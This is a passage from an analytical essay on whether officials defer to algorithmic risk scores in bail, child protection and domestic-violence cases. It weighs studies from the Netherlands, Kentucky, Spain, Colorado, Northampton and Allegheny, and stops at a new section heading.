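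Officials might defer because they trust the machine, lack the time to check it, are given a default decision, or expect less blame if they follow the score. Of these causes, psychologists have studied trust the most. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from a person when they forecast things such as the popularity of songs. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, which is closer to a judge's position. Professionals who regularly make forecasts relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Experiments on lay volunteers may therefore overstate how much judges and caseworkers trust a score.

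Officials who are short of time may defer to a score even if they don't trust it much. Psychologists have linked automation bias to heavy workloads, distraction and complex tasks, and a busy official may accept a score that they would question if they had more time. A default can also lead officials to defer, even when they have plenty of time. Under Allegheny's high-risk protocol, for example, a supervisor who is undecided ends up following the tool.

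An official who thinks the advice is wrong may still follow it for fear of blame. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a decision-maker who faces a penalty for departing from a recommendation, such as a judge who is reluctant to overrule advice to jail somebody. The penalty makes the judge follow the advice more often. Decisions become less efficient because the judge makes less use of what only he or she knows about the case.

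These causes call for different remedies. Teaching judges about a model's errors may correct misplaced trust, but it won't sway a judge who already thinks the score is poor and follows it to avoid blame.

### Three experiments in the Netherlands

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, tested both biases in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). They ran three survey experiments in the Netherlands, with samples of 605 to 1,345 people.

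In the first experiment, participants read a prediction about a teacher's performance together with other evidence that contradicted it. Some participants learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that an equivalent prediction came from a human expert. The comparison tested whether people defer more to algorithms than to human experts. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find that participants followed algorithmic advice more than human advice in this experiment or in their other two.

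That result shows only whether participants followed an algorithm more than an expert, which is a narrower question than the definition of automation bias suggests. If 40 per cent had followed the contradicted prediction whether it came from the algorithm or the expert, the comparison would have shown no automation bias, even though those participants had followed doubtful advice. An agency that introduces a score usually gives advice to officials who used to decide without any, so even the ordinary deference people show to a consultant could lead to mistakes that the officials would not otherwise have made.

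The second experiment repeated the test and varied the teacher's ethnic background. When the advice predicted poor performance, participants were more likely to follow it if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This pattern, called selective adherence, was about as strong with human advice as with algorithmic advice. That is evidence against the hope that officials will treat a computer's prediction more neutrally than a colleague's opinion, but it doesn't suggest that computers make stereotyping worse.

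The researchers ran the third experiment with civil servants, shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Dutch authorities had wrongly accused more than 25,000 people of fraud, sometimes over a clerical error such as a missing signature, and had demanded repayments of up to tens of thousands of euros. Some families went bankrupt or broke up. About 70 per cent of the victims had a migration background. The authorities had used an algorithm to flag high-risk claims, but the officials who handled those claims did not learn which factors had led to the classification, and people who challenged a decision could not get an explanation.

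Like the participants in the earlier experiments, the civil servants showed no automation bias, but they also showed no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination and to algorithms' faults. That is plausible, but the study had no comparable group of civil servants from before the scandal. Civil servants might always have differed from the earlier participants because of their training. After months of news coverage, some may also have guessed what a question about an algorithm and an ethnic-minority teacher was testing.

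Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also see the scandal as an example of selective adherence, since officials were unlikely to override negative predictions about minority applicants. But if the algorithm flagged minority families more often, the victims would have been disproportionately from minorities even if officials had treated every flag alike. Separating the two explanations would require knowing how often officials overrode flags on other families. The scandal is also not a clear example of automation bias, because officials who don't know why the software flagged a claim are unlikely to notice when the flag is wrong. And the size of the repayments depended on how harshly the authorities treated small errors once they had found them.

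The experiments mainly test trust. Participants had no backlog of cases, no default to override and no reason to fear that blame would hurt their careers, so the results don't show whether these pressures make officials defer in a real office. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think it is too soon to dismiss automation bias, because officials may come to trust algorithms as they get used to them. There is little sign of this in the court evidence so far, since judges in Kentucky and Virginia followed the advice less over time.

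Requiring officials to justify their decisions might reduce selective adherence. Earlier psychological research suggests that people think harder and rely less on automation when they expect to explain themselves. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers’ biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat describe a repeat of their experiment in which some participants, chosen at random, are led to expect that they will have to justify their decisions. The conference abstract gives the hypothesis and design but no findings.

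How often officials defer to the score may depend heavily on which decisions they have to justify. Judges who must give reasons for every decision have an incentive to think about each case. Kentucky's judges and Allegheny's supervisors must give reasons only when they depart from the recommended action, so agreeing is easier.

### Recommendations to Kentucky's judges

Kentucky judges already had risk predictions when a 2011 bail law introduced recommendations. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses this timing to study whether the recommendations changed judges' decisions, separately from any effect of the predictions.

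Kentucky's tool at the time was a checklist that added up points for things such as missed court dates and pending cases. A total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. A pretrial officer called the judge within a day of the arrest and described the case, and the judge decided in a few minutes. The officer could mention the risk level but not the points. From June 2011, the officer had to mention the level and, for low- and moderate-risk defendants, the law's recommendation of release without money bail. A judge could override the recommendation with a reason as short as "flight risk".

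The state kept its method of calculating risk but had to choose the score below which it would recommend release. It chose 14, so its recommendation covered about 90 per cent of defendants, whereas judges had been releasing only 32 per cent without money bail. A cutoff of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. The risk predictions would have been the same with either cutoff, so choosing 14 was a policy decision about how many people to release.

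Albright studies about 131,000 initial bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. The simplest comparison uses high-risk defendants as the control group because they received no recommendation. After the law took effect, release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points more among low- and moderate-risk defendants than among high-risk ones, an increase of about half relative to the starting rate of 31 per cent.

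The more precise comparison looks at defendants on either side of a boundary between risk levels. At the boundary between moderate and high risk, a person with 13 points and a person with 14 have similar records. After June 2011, only the person with 13 had a recommendation for release. But that person also had a milder label and was less likely to have a previous felony conviction, so a simple comparison would mix three influences. The difference in label and the difference in convictions existed before the law too, and Albright subtracts the earlier gap from the later one:

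| Boundary | Gap in release without money bail before June 2011 | Gap after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high risk | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low and moderate risk | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

Some judges may not have heard the risk level before the law required officers to mention it, so part of the 6.2 points may have come from new information. The second row addresses this by comparing people on either side of the boundary between low and moderate risk. Both groups received the same recommendation, so the gap between them reflects only the use of the label. The gap was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after. Since 7.9 is about 80 per cent of 9.9, Albright infers that judges were already using the levels in about 80 per cent of cases. Allowing for the other 20 per cent puts the effect of the recommendation between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Only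 16 per cent of people with 14 points were released without money bail, so the recommendation raised the rate for borderline defendants by roughly 30 to 40 per cent.

Albright also looked at people accused of misdemeanours who had no risk factors, and whom a judge can easily see are low-risk without a tool. Even in this group, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent.

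This is stronger evidence that advice changes decisions than the overall rise after the law, because it separates the recommendation from the score. However, Kentucky changed its risk formula in March 2011, so there are fewer than three months of usable data from before the law, and the estimate for that period is noisy. The 80 per cent figure is based on a two-point difference that could be due to chance. The data also end in 2013, before much of the statewide increase had faded. The Albright paper was still under revision for an economics journal in December 2025.

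Where the law recommended release, the share of defendants whom judges released without requiring money rose from 31 to 46 per cent, so judges still rejected the advice and required money or detention in about half of these cases. Their response might not count as automation bias, since nothing in the study suggests that they ignored evidence that the advice was wrong.

The effect may have been larger in immigration detention. Albright cites a 2024 paper by David Hausman, who found that releases by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by half after the agency removed release recommendations from its risk tool. But the agency changed the predictions at the same time, so the fall can't be attributed solely to removing the recommendations.

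### Whether advice protects judges from blame

Albright argues that the recommendation worked by making mistakes less costly to judges. In her model, a judge who releases somebody without money bail risks criticism if that person commits a crime or misses court. A judge who demands money bail risks a cost if the defendant can't pay and stays in jail. The judge chooses release without money bail when

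p × m < q × d

Here p is the chance of misconduct after release, and m is the judge's loss if it happens. q is the chance that money bail keeps the person in jail, and d is the judge's loss from that detention.

If, to use invented numbers, q is 0.5, d is 1 and m is 5, the judge will release only people whose chance of misconduct is below 10 per cent. If the legislature then recommends release and the judge expects half as much criticism if something goes wrong, m falls to 2.5 and the judge will release anyone below 20 per cent. A defendant with a 15 per cent chance of misconduct now goes home without paying, although the judge's estimate of the danger has not changed.

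The model assumes that judges care here only about their reputation, and that nobody blames a judge who demanded money bail for what the defendant does later. But it provides a clear test of whether a recommendation matters only as information about risk. If it did, judges who already knew the risk level should not have responded to the recommendation. They did respond, so information about risk cannot be the only reason it mattered.

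Blame is one of several remaining explanations. Judges may have thought they should respect the legislature's wishes. The new law also gave them a line between cases that deserve money bail and cases that don't, which the risk levels had not done. And agreeing with the recommendation took slightly less effort than giving a reason for departing from it. Albright words the claim more cautiously in the abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website than in the full paper. In the abstract, she writes of recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions" and does not mention liability.

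Some evidence suggests that judges fear criticism. Albright points out that judges in the bail study by Angelova and colleagues became stricter after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime. She also describes the Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail went on to kill. Critics argued, among other things, that the bail decision did not fit the man's risk assessment.

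The public doesn't seem to give judges the protection this argument assumes. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, asked Americans to read about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian. In one version the judge decides alone. In others the judge agrees or disagrees with advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. The researchers pooled two samples, of 923 and 1,842 people.

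Respondents blamed the judge about 9 per cent more when an algorithm had also recommended probation than when the judge had decided alone, and about 6 per cent more when the judge had overruled an algorithm's advice to imprison the driver. They blamed the algorithm for its bad advice, but did not blame the judge any less. These effects were small, and in a second experiment with a new sample Ozer and colleagues found no significant difference between a judge who had an algorithm's advice and one who had none. Some respondents thought that a judge who agreed with the algorithm had given up the duty to think independently, and blamed the judge more for it.

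Judges may nonetheless believe that advice protects them, and Albright's argument depends on what they believe. A judge may also worry less about the average voter than about a newspaper or an election opponent. And the advice in Kentucky had the authority of a statute, which may give a judge a better excuse than the algorithm described in the survey, which was designed by computer scientists and criminal justice experts.

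Fear of blame can also lead officials to disregard the score, as it did with the Virginia pretrial officer who would not pass on some recommendations to release. A recommendation protects an official only if following it would look reasonable after something went wrong, so we expect fear of blame to make officials defer more to advice to detain than to advice to release. The size of the effect in Kentucky is more striking because judges there moved towards advice to release.

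### Spain's VioGén and the 95 per cent figure

People who believe that officials defer often cite a Spanish police tool called VioGén. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, an officer asks her a fixed set of questions, such as whether the man abuses drugs and whether she has recently told him that she wants to leave. The officer enters her answers, and a formula weighs them to place her in one of five risk categories, from negligible to extreme. According to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), women with low scores mostly get follow-up calls, while an extreme score can bring 24-hour surveillance. A press report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI, adds that women rated medium risk or higher have a right to police protection.

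Officers can change the category if they think it is wrong. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that they keep it in 95 per cent of cases, and concludes that the police are in effect leaving the decision to an algorithm. Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, examined the system from outside with the Ana Bella Foundation after nothing came of its offer to the government of a free internal audit. The audit also found that only 35 per cent of women knew their risk score, so many victims could not challenge a mistake that an officer had missed.

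The 95 per cent figure is probably older than the audit, because AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) attributes the same percentage to a 2014 study. The audit may be repeating that result, in which case the two sources are not independent evidence. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reported that the Spanish government announced a major overhaul of the programme in January 2025, so the figure may be poor evidence of what officers do now.

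Even an up-to-date figure of 95 per cent would not by itself prove that officers defer to the formula. Like the agreement rates in Allegheny and Dane County, it includes cases where the official would have reached the same conclusion anyway. Here, the officer and the formula also work from the same answers. Because the officer writes down those answers, the officer can influence the category before it appears, as some of Virginia's pretrial officers did with their own form.

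The rules also inflate the figure. According to the report in the AI Incident Database, officers may raise the category but never lower it. An officer who thinks the tool has overestimated the risk has to keep its result, and the records count this as agreement. So the figure means only that officers raised the category in about one case in twenty.

To measure deference, we would need to know how often officers gave way when they disagreed with the tool. Suppose that in 100 cases officers privately think the tool's risk category is too low 15 times, but raise it only 5 times. They keep the tool's category in 95 cases, but they give way in 10 of the 15 where they think a woman needs more protection. If they instead think the category is too low only 5 times and raise it every time, they still keep it in 95 cases but never defer. The police could tell these situations apart by having officers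 record their own assessment before they see the category.

If officers do defer to the score, they may have reasons other than trusting it. Raising a case from low to medium risk entitles the woman to protection that the local force must provide. An officer might leave a doubtful score unchanged because patrols are scarce or because changing it means more work. Leaving it unchanged may also feel safe, since the Interior Ministry had to pay when a Spanish court awarded compensation in 2020 over a miscalculated risk.

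The best-known individual case is that of Lobna Hemid, who reported her husband to the Madrid police in 2022. VioGén classed her as low-risk. According to another press report in the AI Incident Database, the police accepted the result and she went home without further protection. Her husband spent one night in jail, and seven weeks later he stabbed her to death. The case shows what can happen when officers accept a badly wrong score, but we can't tell from it whether they would have protected her without VioGén. Even a good forecast will class some women as low-risk who are later killed, because murder is rare and hard to predict in individual cases.

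According to the same report, the system also reduced repeat attacks overall. If so, officers who usually keep its result may do more good than officers who trust their own impressions. Agreeing with a tool does harm only when the tool is wrong and the official could have known it.

Similar caution would apply to other tools whose results staff can change. Prisons in Catalonia use RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. Until 2019, job centres in Poland sorted unemployed people into profiles that determined what help they could get. A low rate of changes in either system could mean that staff deferred to the tool, that its predictions were good, or that staff had already adjusted the answers used to produce the result.

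### Wrong scores as a test

Agreement with scores known to be wrong is much better evidence of deference. If a calculation mistake makes a score too high, nothing in the file supports the extra points, so an official reading it would have no other reason to judge the person that much riskier. If the official still decides more harshly than officials did for similar people with correct scores, the difference would have to come from the score.

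Mistakes in calculating recommended sentences provide one such test. Albright describes a 2012 study of these mistakes by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl. The recommendations came from sentencing guidelines, which are older and simpler than risk software. Among otherwise similar cases, recommendations that were mistakenly too high or too low changed the sentences judges imposed, so the judges cannot merely have been agreeing with advice that matched their own reading of the case.

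This shows that the recommendation influenced the judges, but automation bias also requires disregarding evidence. A judge who has no reason to suspect an arithmetical error isn't doing that by relying on the figure. The clearest test would give some officials a wrong score with visible signs that it is wrong, and compare their decisions with those of officials who saw the correct score. Researchers can do this with invented teachers in a survey, as Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did. They can hardly give police officers false scores for real women, so field evidence depends on accidental faults, such as the one in Allegheny that caused call screeners to see miscalculated scores.

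## The view that officials decide better with the score

An official can catch a wrong score only by using information about the case that the tool lacks. A more hopeful view also relies on this information, holding that it complements the score, so officials decide better with the score than without it.

### What the score and the official each know

A family's records may cover many years and several agencies, and officials have little time to read them. Allegheny's head of analytics told Statecraft, an online publication, that call screeners might get only a brief narrative from a caller who may not know the family's full story. A model can go through the whole file in a moment and weigh every family's history the same way.

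The official knows what the caller has just reported. The Colorado model doesn't use the current allegation at all, because the text of new reports never reaches the state servers on which it runs. The official can also judge whether stepping in would help, which takes two forecasts:

benefit of investigating = expected harm without an investigation − expected harm with one

A risk score at best estimates the harm to expect if nobody investigates. Suppose Mia has a 40 per cent chance of being harmed, but an investigator visited last month and another visit would only lower the chance to 39 per cent. Leo has a 10 per cent chance, and a visit would halve it because a violent relative has just moved in. An agency with one free investigator prevents five times as much harm by visiting Leo, but a list sorted by risk puts Mia first. Cases like Mia's are probably common, since Grimon and Mills report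 that the Colorado agency had investigated 30 per cent of the highest-scoring children within the previous year.

To decide better with the score, officials need to know where their own knowledge is better than the tool's. Grimon and Mills cite a 2024 review by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, which suggests that people gain more from an algorithm when they have more expertise in the task than it does and know where their advantage lies. The Colorado workers knew that the score summarised a family's history and left out the new allegation, so it was clear that assessing the allegation was their job. Allegheny's second version includes the allegation, which makes it harder for a screener to tell whether the score has already counted a worrying fact.

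### Fewer hospital visits in Colorado

In the Colorado county, three or four teams met every weekday morning to go through new reports. The tool showed a score for about half of the families, and teams wrote "No Score" in their notes for the others. Managers encouraged teams to consult the tool but did not require it. The teams' notes contain at least 73 per cent of the available scores. Teams investigated about 30 per cent of reports, and having the score did not change that rate.

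To see what happened to the children, Grimon and Mills counted six kinds of hospital visit that earlier research links to abuse or neglect. The hospital records ended in June 2022, so they could follow the earliest families for well over a year but the latest for only two or three months. In the table, the p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

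| Kind of hospital visit | Visits per 1,000 children without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority (emergency, urgent or trauma) | 543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit, such as some asthma attacks | 137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 79 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 15 | −34% | 0.142 |
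| Maltreatment recorded by the hospital | 12 | −16% | 0.585 |

All six rates fell, but none of the falls is statistically significant by itself at the usual threshold. The rates are also not independent, since one emergency visit for a broken arm counts as both high priority and an injury. For injuries, the data are compatible with anything from a 43 per cent fall to a 2 per cent rise. The central estimate has also changed since the first 2025 version of the paper, where it was a 29 per cent fall.

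The main result is for a harm index that averages the six measures, giving rare kinds of visit as much weight as common ones. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower when the score was available (p = 0.046). This average effect is about a ninth of the gap between children whom the authorities removed from home during the trial and other children, with the removed children scoring 0.46 standard deviations higher.

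A result this close to the threshold for statistical significance is more convincing if the researchers chose their measure before seeing the data. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2020), where economists publish their plans for experiments, dates from before the trial began. The original plan included hospital claims for injuries and emergency visits among dozens of other outcomes. According to the registry, Grimon and Mills added a more detailed list of hospital measures in September 2022, six months after the trial had ended but before they received the hospital records. They had not specified the combined index in advance. They tried other ways of combining the visits, and the least favourable, a count of distinct visits, gave a 13 per cent fall with a p-value of 0.100. The finding therefore doesn't depend entirely on the choice of index, though its statistical significance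 partly does.

Two other checks support it. The total number of hospital visits did not fall significantly, which makes it less likely that families had merely become reluctant to seek care. The tool was also temporarily unavailable when the team tried to look up scores for 11 per cent of the children assigned to have one. These children fared about as well as the control group, as we would expect if seeing the score made the difference, though with only about 250 children this comparison could have missed a modest effect.

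Grimon and Mills also split the children into four groups by the date of their first report. The benefit was similar in the first three groups and absent in the last. They think too little time had passed for an effect to show in the last group, which is plausible. But judges in Kentucky and Virginia used their tools less over the years, and a 17-month trial can't rule out the same decline among child-protection workers.

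### The same number of investigations, but different children

A score could make children safer even though teams did not investigate more of the high-scoring ones, because it could change which children they investigated. Of 100 children who score 18, for example, teams would investigate about 30 with or without the score, but they could be a different 30. When scores were hidden, teams were also about as likely to investigate low-scoring families as high-scoring ones, partly because the allegation and the law often mattered more than a family's past.

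Because of random assignment, the two groups of children were on average in equal danger to begin with. If uninvestigated children later came to less harm in the group with scores, that would suggest the score helped teams send investigators to the riskier children. The harm index of uninvestigated children was 0.06 standard deviations lower with the score, although this difference is significant only at the looser 10 per cent level. Better use of other help could also have lowered the index, because the agency sent some uninvestigated families a visitor or offered them voluntary services.

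The investigators' findings are better evidence. They found an injury in 6 per cent of the children they visited when officials had decided without the score, and in about 11 per cent when officials had used it. Caseworkers recorded these injuries, which had happened before the visit, so the finding doesn't rely on hospital data. Investigators did not normally see the score, so they probably didn't just look harder at some children.

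The size of the effect is harder to believe than its direction. There were 34 fewer injury visits per 1,000 children. If better-chosen investigations explain this, the whole reduction must come from children who got an investigation, or avoided one, because of the score. Suppose the score changed who received 100 of the 300 investigations. Each change would then have prevented a third of an injury visit on average, although the average child in the control group had only a sixth of one during the entire follow-up. Investigations would have to help the newly chosen children a great deal.

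That could happen if a few children were in extreme danger, and there are signs that they were. Without the score, 1.5 per cent of children ended up in the worst one per cent of the whole sample on the harm index, compared with 0.6 per cent with it, a difference of about 20 children in a trial of this size. If those 20 would otherwise have been around six standard deviations above the average, they could account for the entire effect on the index, and some children in the worst one per cent were as much as 29 above it. More than half of the children with hospital-confirmed maltreatment were also in the worst one per cent, so these may be the children the agency exists to find. But a result that depends on 20 children could be quite different in a second trial. Grimon and Mills report that the benefit also appears when they count only whether each child had any visits, rather than how many.

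The paper's claim that the tool pays for itself depends on the same 20 children. Grimon and Mills assume that the tool prevented their maltreatment and that each case would have cost the government at least $62,500, for a total saving of at least $1.25 million. The tool cost about $280,000 over two years. The researchers acknowledge that many of the children may already have been victims before the trial, but even a quarter of that saving would exceed the tool's cost.

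The benefits were concentrated in three kinds of harder case: those where the team's notes mentioned uncertainty, those that took at least 15 minutes to discuss, and those where the child had recently been in hospital. The score may have saved teams the work of piecing together a family's past and left them more time to think. Another possible explanation is that there was more harm to prevent in these cases, because in the control group, children in all three kinds of case came to more harm than other children.

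The teams' notes are only modest evidence that the score redirected attention. Mentions of siblings or custody rose by about 4 percentage points when teams had the score, and so did time-related words. Those words included "new" and "current" but also "past" and "previous", so a team that spent longer on old files would have shown the same increase. The researchers had also written in the registry that they were particularly interested in attention to the severity of the current allegation, which these word counts don't quite measure.

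### What the algorithm might have done alone

Complementarity also requires that workers with the score do better than the score would by itself. Grimon and Mills imagine an agency that investigates the 30 per cent of children with the highest predicted risk and nobody else. They then work out how the control group would have fared under that rule. Sometimes the rule and the team agree, and the outcome is already known. Where they disagree, the researchers have to make assumptions:

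| What the team did without the score | What the rule would do | Estimated harm under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | Investigate | The harm that occurred |
| Did not investigate | Not investigate | The harm that occurred |
| Investigated | Not investigate | The harm that occurred, assuming the visit had done no good |
| Did not investigate | Investigate | The harm that occurred, minus an assumed benefit from a visit |

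Assuming that the lost visits did no good favors the algorithm, because the rule then loses nothing by giving up the team's investigations. The researchers tried many values for the benefit of the added visits. Even against this best case for the algorithm, workers with the score did better as long as a visit lowered a child's harm by less than one standard deviation, which is already about twice the gap between removed children and others. If visits helped more than that, the results were about equal.

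According to the abstract, workers and the algorithm together would outperform automation. The evidence on children's safety is weaker than this claim suggests, because the difference between workers using the algorithm and the algorithm's best case was not statistically significant. Still, automation would probably do worse than its best case, so the estimate leans in the workers' favour. Colorado law would also forbid full automation.

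The exercise also cannot show that the algorithm alone would do better than workers alone. It assumes that losing visits does no harm and that adding visits helps, which guarantees that the rule does better than the control group.

The county could have required an investigation of every child with a very high score, as Allegheny does by default. When teams could not see the score, the uninvestigated children who would have scored 20 later came to about 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average, so investigating all of them might have helped. When teams could see the score, the children scoring 20 whom they did not investigate came to only about 0.1 standard deviations more harm than average. The teams had apparently found most of the endangered children without a rule, though this comparison involves few children and its p-value is 0.07.

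### More foster placements in Northampton

The Valley Ledger's *Centre for Social Data Analytics to develop a Decision Aid Tool* describes a score that predicts a child's long-term chance of further involvement with child welfare. In a 14-month trial of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, supervisors received the score alongside the usual case records.

Baron and colleagues found that when supervisors had the score, children at the highest predicted risk became more likely to enter foster care and to receive services, while little changed for children at lower risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell. Unlike the Colorado teams, then, the Northampton agency shifted its efforts towards high-scoring children, but both trials reported that children did better.

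Fewer later reports may mean that children were safer, but they could also result from more foster placements. A teacher who worries about a pupil's parents has less reason to call the hotline once the child no longer lives with them. Suppose that, without the score, an agency places 10 of 100 high-risk children in foster care, and 40 of the 100 have a new report within a year. If the score leads the agency to place five more, three of whom would otherwise have been reported again, the number of children with a new report drops from 40 to 37, even though the other 95 are no safer.

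Those three missing reports might still mean that placement prevented real harm, as the agency intended, if the parents would have hurt the children and the foster homes are safe. But if the reports would have been unfounded, the agency separated three families and counted the drop in reports as an improvement.

Knowing the size of the fall would help to separate these possibilities. In the example, five extra placements can remove at most five children from the count. If the number of children with a new report fell by ten, at least five of them must have been helped by something else, such as the added services, or gone unnoticed for some other reason. The abstract gives the direction of the effects in Northampton but not their size, so we can't tell from it how much of the fall the placements could explain.

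Services might also increase reports, because they bring more professionals into a family's life, and professionals make many of the reports that agencies receive. A fall in reports despite this would be encouraging. But a nurse or counsellor who already knows the family's caseworker may call that person instead of the hotline, and the concern would then never appear as a new report.

The Colorado trial shows that reports and injuries can be only loosely connected. Later reports fell by only about 5 per cent when the score was available, which could easily be chance, while the harm index fell. Reports from the police, which investigators confirm relatively often, fell by 12.5 per cent, and those from schools and similar sources rose by 7.6 per cent, though neither change was statistically significant. Grimon and Mills conclude that studies of child protection need measures from outside the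 agency, such as hospital visits. They have some interest in this conclusion because their trial succeeded on the hospital measures, but the argument is sound. It applies more strongly in Northampton, where the score changed how many children stayed at home and so could be reported.

If the children in Northampton really were safer, that would be good evidence that officials can decide better with a score, but it would not show complementarity. Supervisors gave more help and more placements to the children whom the model ranked highest, and a simple rule based on the score might have done the same. Supervisors may have done better than such a rule, for example in choosing which high-scoring children needed to leave home, but comparing supervisors with and without the score can't show whether they did.

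Another difficulty is that the score predicts involvement with child welfare, which includes foster care. When supervisors place more high-scoring children in foster care, they make the model's predictions come true. The tool could then look more accurate each year without getting any better at finding children in danger. Anyone who checks or retrains it on later records would have to allow for this.

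### Allegheny's evaluations

Allegheny has used its tool for longer than either of these counties, but nobody randomised who saw the score, so the evidence about its effect on children is weaker. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) uses interrupted time series, which projects the trend from before a change and compares it with what happened afterwards. The share of children whom screeners sent to investigation had been falling, and it stopped falling when the county introduced the tool. The tool caused this only if the decline would otherwise have continued, and a declining rate has to level off at some point.

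Even if the tool did halt the decline, more investigations don't necessarily mean better decisions, so the evaluators also measured accuracy. They counted a decision to close a report as accurate if nobody reported the child again within 60 days. By this measure, accuracy may have fallen slightly after the tool was introduced, mostly for children aged four to six. But 60 days is a short time in which to judge a model that predicts two years ahead, and a new report is an imperfect sign of a mistake, for the same reasons as in Northampton.

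Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023), a commentary sympathetic to neither side, calls the results somewhat disappointing for people who had expected a larger gain in accuracy. The results come from an earlier version of the tool, which the county replaced in December 2018 with one that had a new target, new data and a new display, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). The evaluation also measured the tool together with the policies that came with it, including the default to investigate high-risk families, so it can't isolate the effect of the score.

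Other changes in the same months obscured the tool's effect on services in the county's 2023 evaluation of the newer version. The evidence that screeners responded to the score is firmer. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* reports that screeners' decisions are more closely aligned with the predicted risk of removal than they were before the tool. That counts against the view that officials decide as they always did. Whether this shift helped children depends on whether investigations do more good for families with high scores. The Colorado teams seem to have improved their decisions without a similar shift.

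### The developers' part in the research

Much of this research involves one group of developers. The Centre for Social Data Analytics in New Zealand, which Rhema Vaithianathan directs, built the Colorado tool. The centre's *CSDA contracted to build decision aid tool for Northampton County, PA* lists Northampton's as its fourth such tool for a county, after Allegheny's and two in Colorado. Vaithianathan also co-wrote Rittenhouse and colleagues' study of racial gaps in Allegheny and the study that compared morning and afternoon screening sessions in a western county.

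In the Colorado trial, the centre gave Grimon and Mills the scores and the record of which families were assigned to each group. An error in the centre's code disrupted some of those assignments, so the researchers had to drop 238 children. They also thank Vaithianathan and the centre for feedback throughout, and describe the trial as part of a wider research programme that she leads with Emily Putnam-Hornstein. But a centre at Princeton University paid for the trial, and the developers had no access to the hospital records, so they could not have built the model to do well on them.

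Stanford University researchers carried out Allegheny's 2019 evaluation after winning a county contract. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017) discloses that the same foundations paid for the tool's development and its evaluation. The evaluators reported a possible loss of accuracy, even though that arrangement might have encouraged a flattering report. A subtler risk is that developers and their partners tend to run trials in agencies that want the tool and have prepared their staff to use it. The Colorado workers had trained on examples of when to set the score aside, so an agency that installs the same software without that training may get a different result.

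## The view that a score cannot be followed or checked without a stated decision standard

An official who has learned when to set a score aside, as the Colorado workers did, still has to decide how much risk justifies acting. Some people think the agency must settle that question before it hands out scores, by publishing a decision standard that defines what counts in a case and how much risk is enough. Without one, they argue, officials can't follow a score consistently and nobody can check whether they used it well. The evidence is stronger for the claim about checking.

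### Target, legal test and aim

A score's target can differ from the question the official has to answer. Allegheny's tool forecasts whether a court will remove a child within two years. Its screeners can close only reports of suspected neglect, or of other conditions short of abuse that the caller thinks warrant intervention, according to Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*. Cheng and Chouldechova also point out that workers may focus on imminent risk to the child, while the tool assesses long-term risk.

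The Colorado workers learned in training that a high score doesn't justify an investigation when the new allegation is too slight. An investigation may also be justified when the predicted risk is low. For example, a toddler whose mother left him alone last night may be in danger now but unlikely to enter foster care, because his grandparents would take him in. A screener who investigates his family has gone against the forecast but may have applied the law correctly.

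Bail has a similar gap between what judges must decide and what the tool predicts. Judges generally have to impose the least restrictive conditions that will protect the public and bring the defendant back to court. A typical bail tool forecasts missed hearings and new arrests. If it predicts any new arrest, shoplifting counts as much as assault, though a judge thinking about public safety would care far more about the assault. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that developers make a normative choice when they decide what a tool will predict, and often leave that choice implicit. They add that arrest records show whom the police arrested, not who committed crimes.

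Officials also have aims that neither the score's target nor the law covers. Virginia's judges wanted to show mercy to young defendants, whatever their risk. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) describes a Canadian child-welfare agency that wanted to protect children and also to avoid supervising families for longer than necessary. A forecast of maltreatment helps with the first aim but provides little information about the second. The paper's review of earlier research describes a recurring complaint that child-welfare tools focus on a family's failings, and so lead agencies towards punishment when the goal is to improve children's lives.

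If an agency tells staff to "consider the score", each of them must decide how to combine the forecast with the legal test and their own aims, and two conscientious people may do that differently.

### A score that helps bring about the event it predicts

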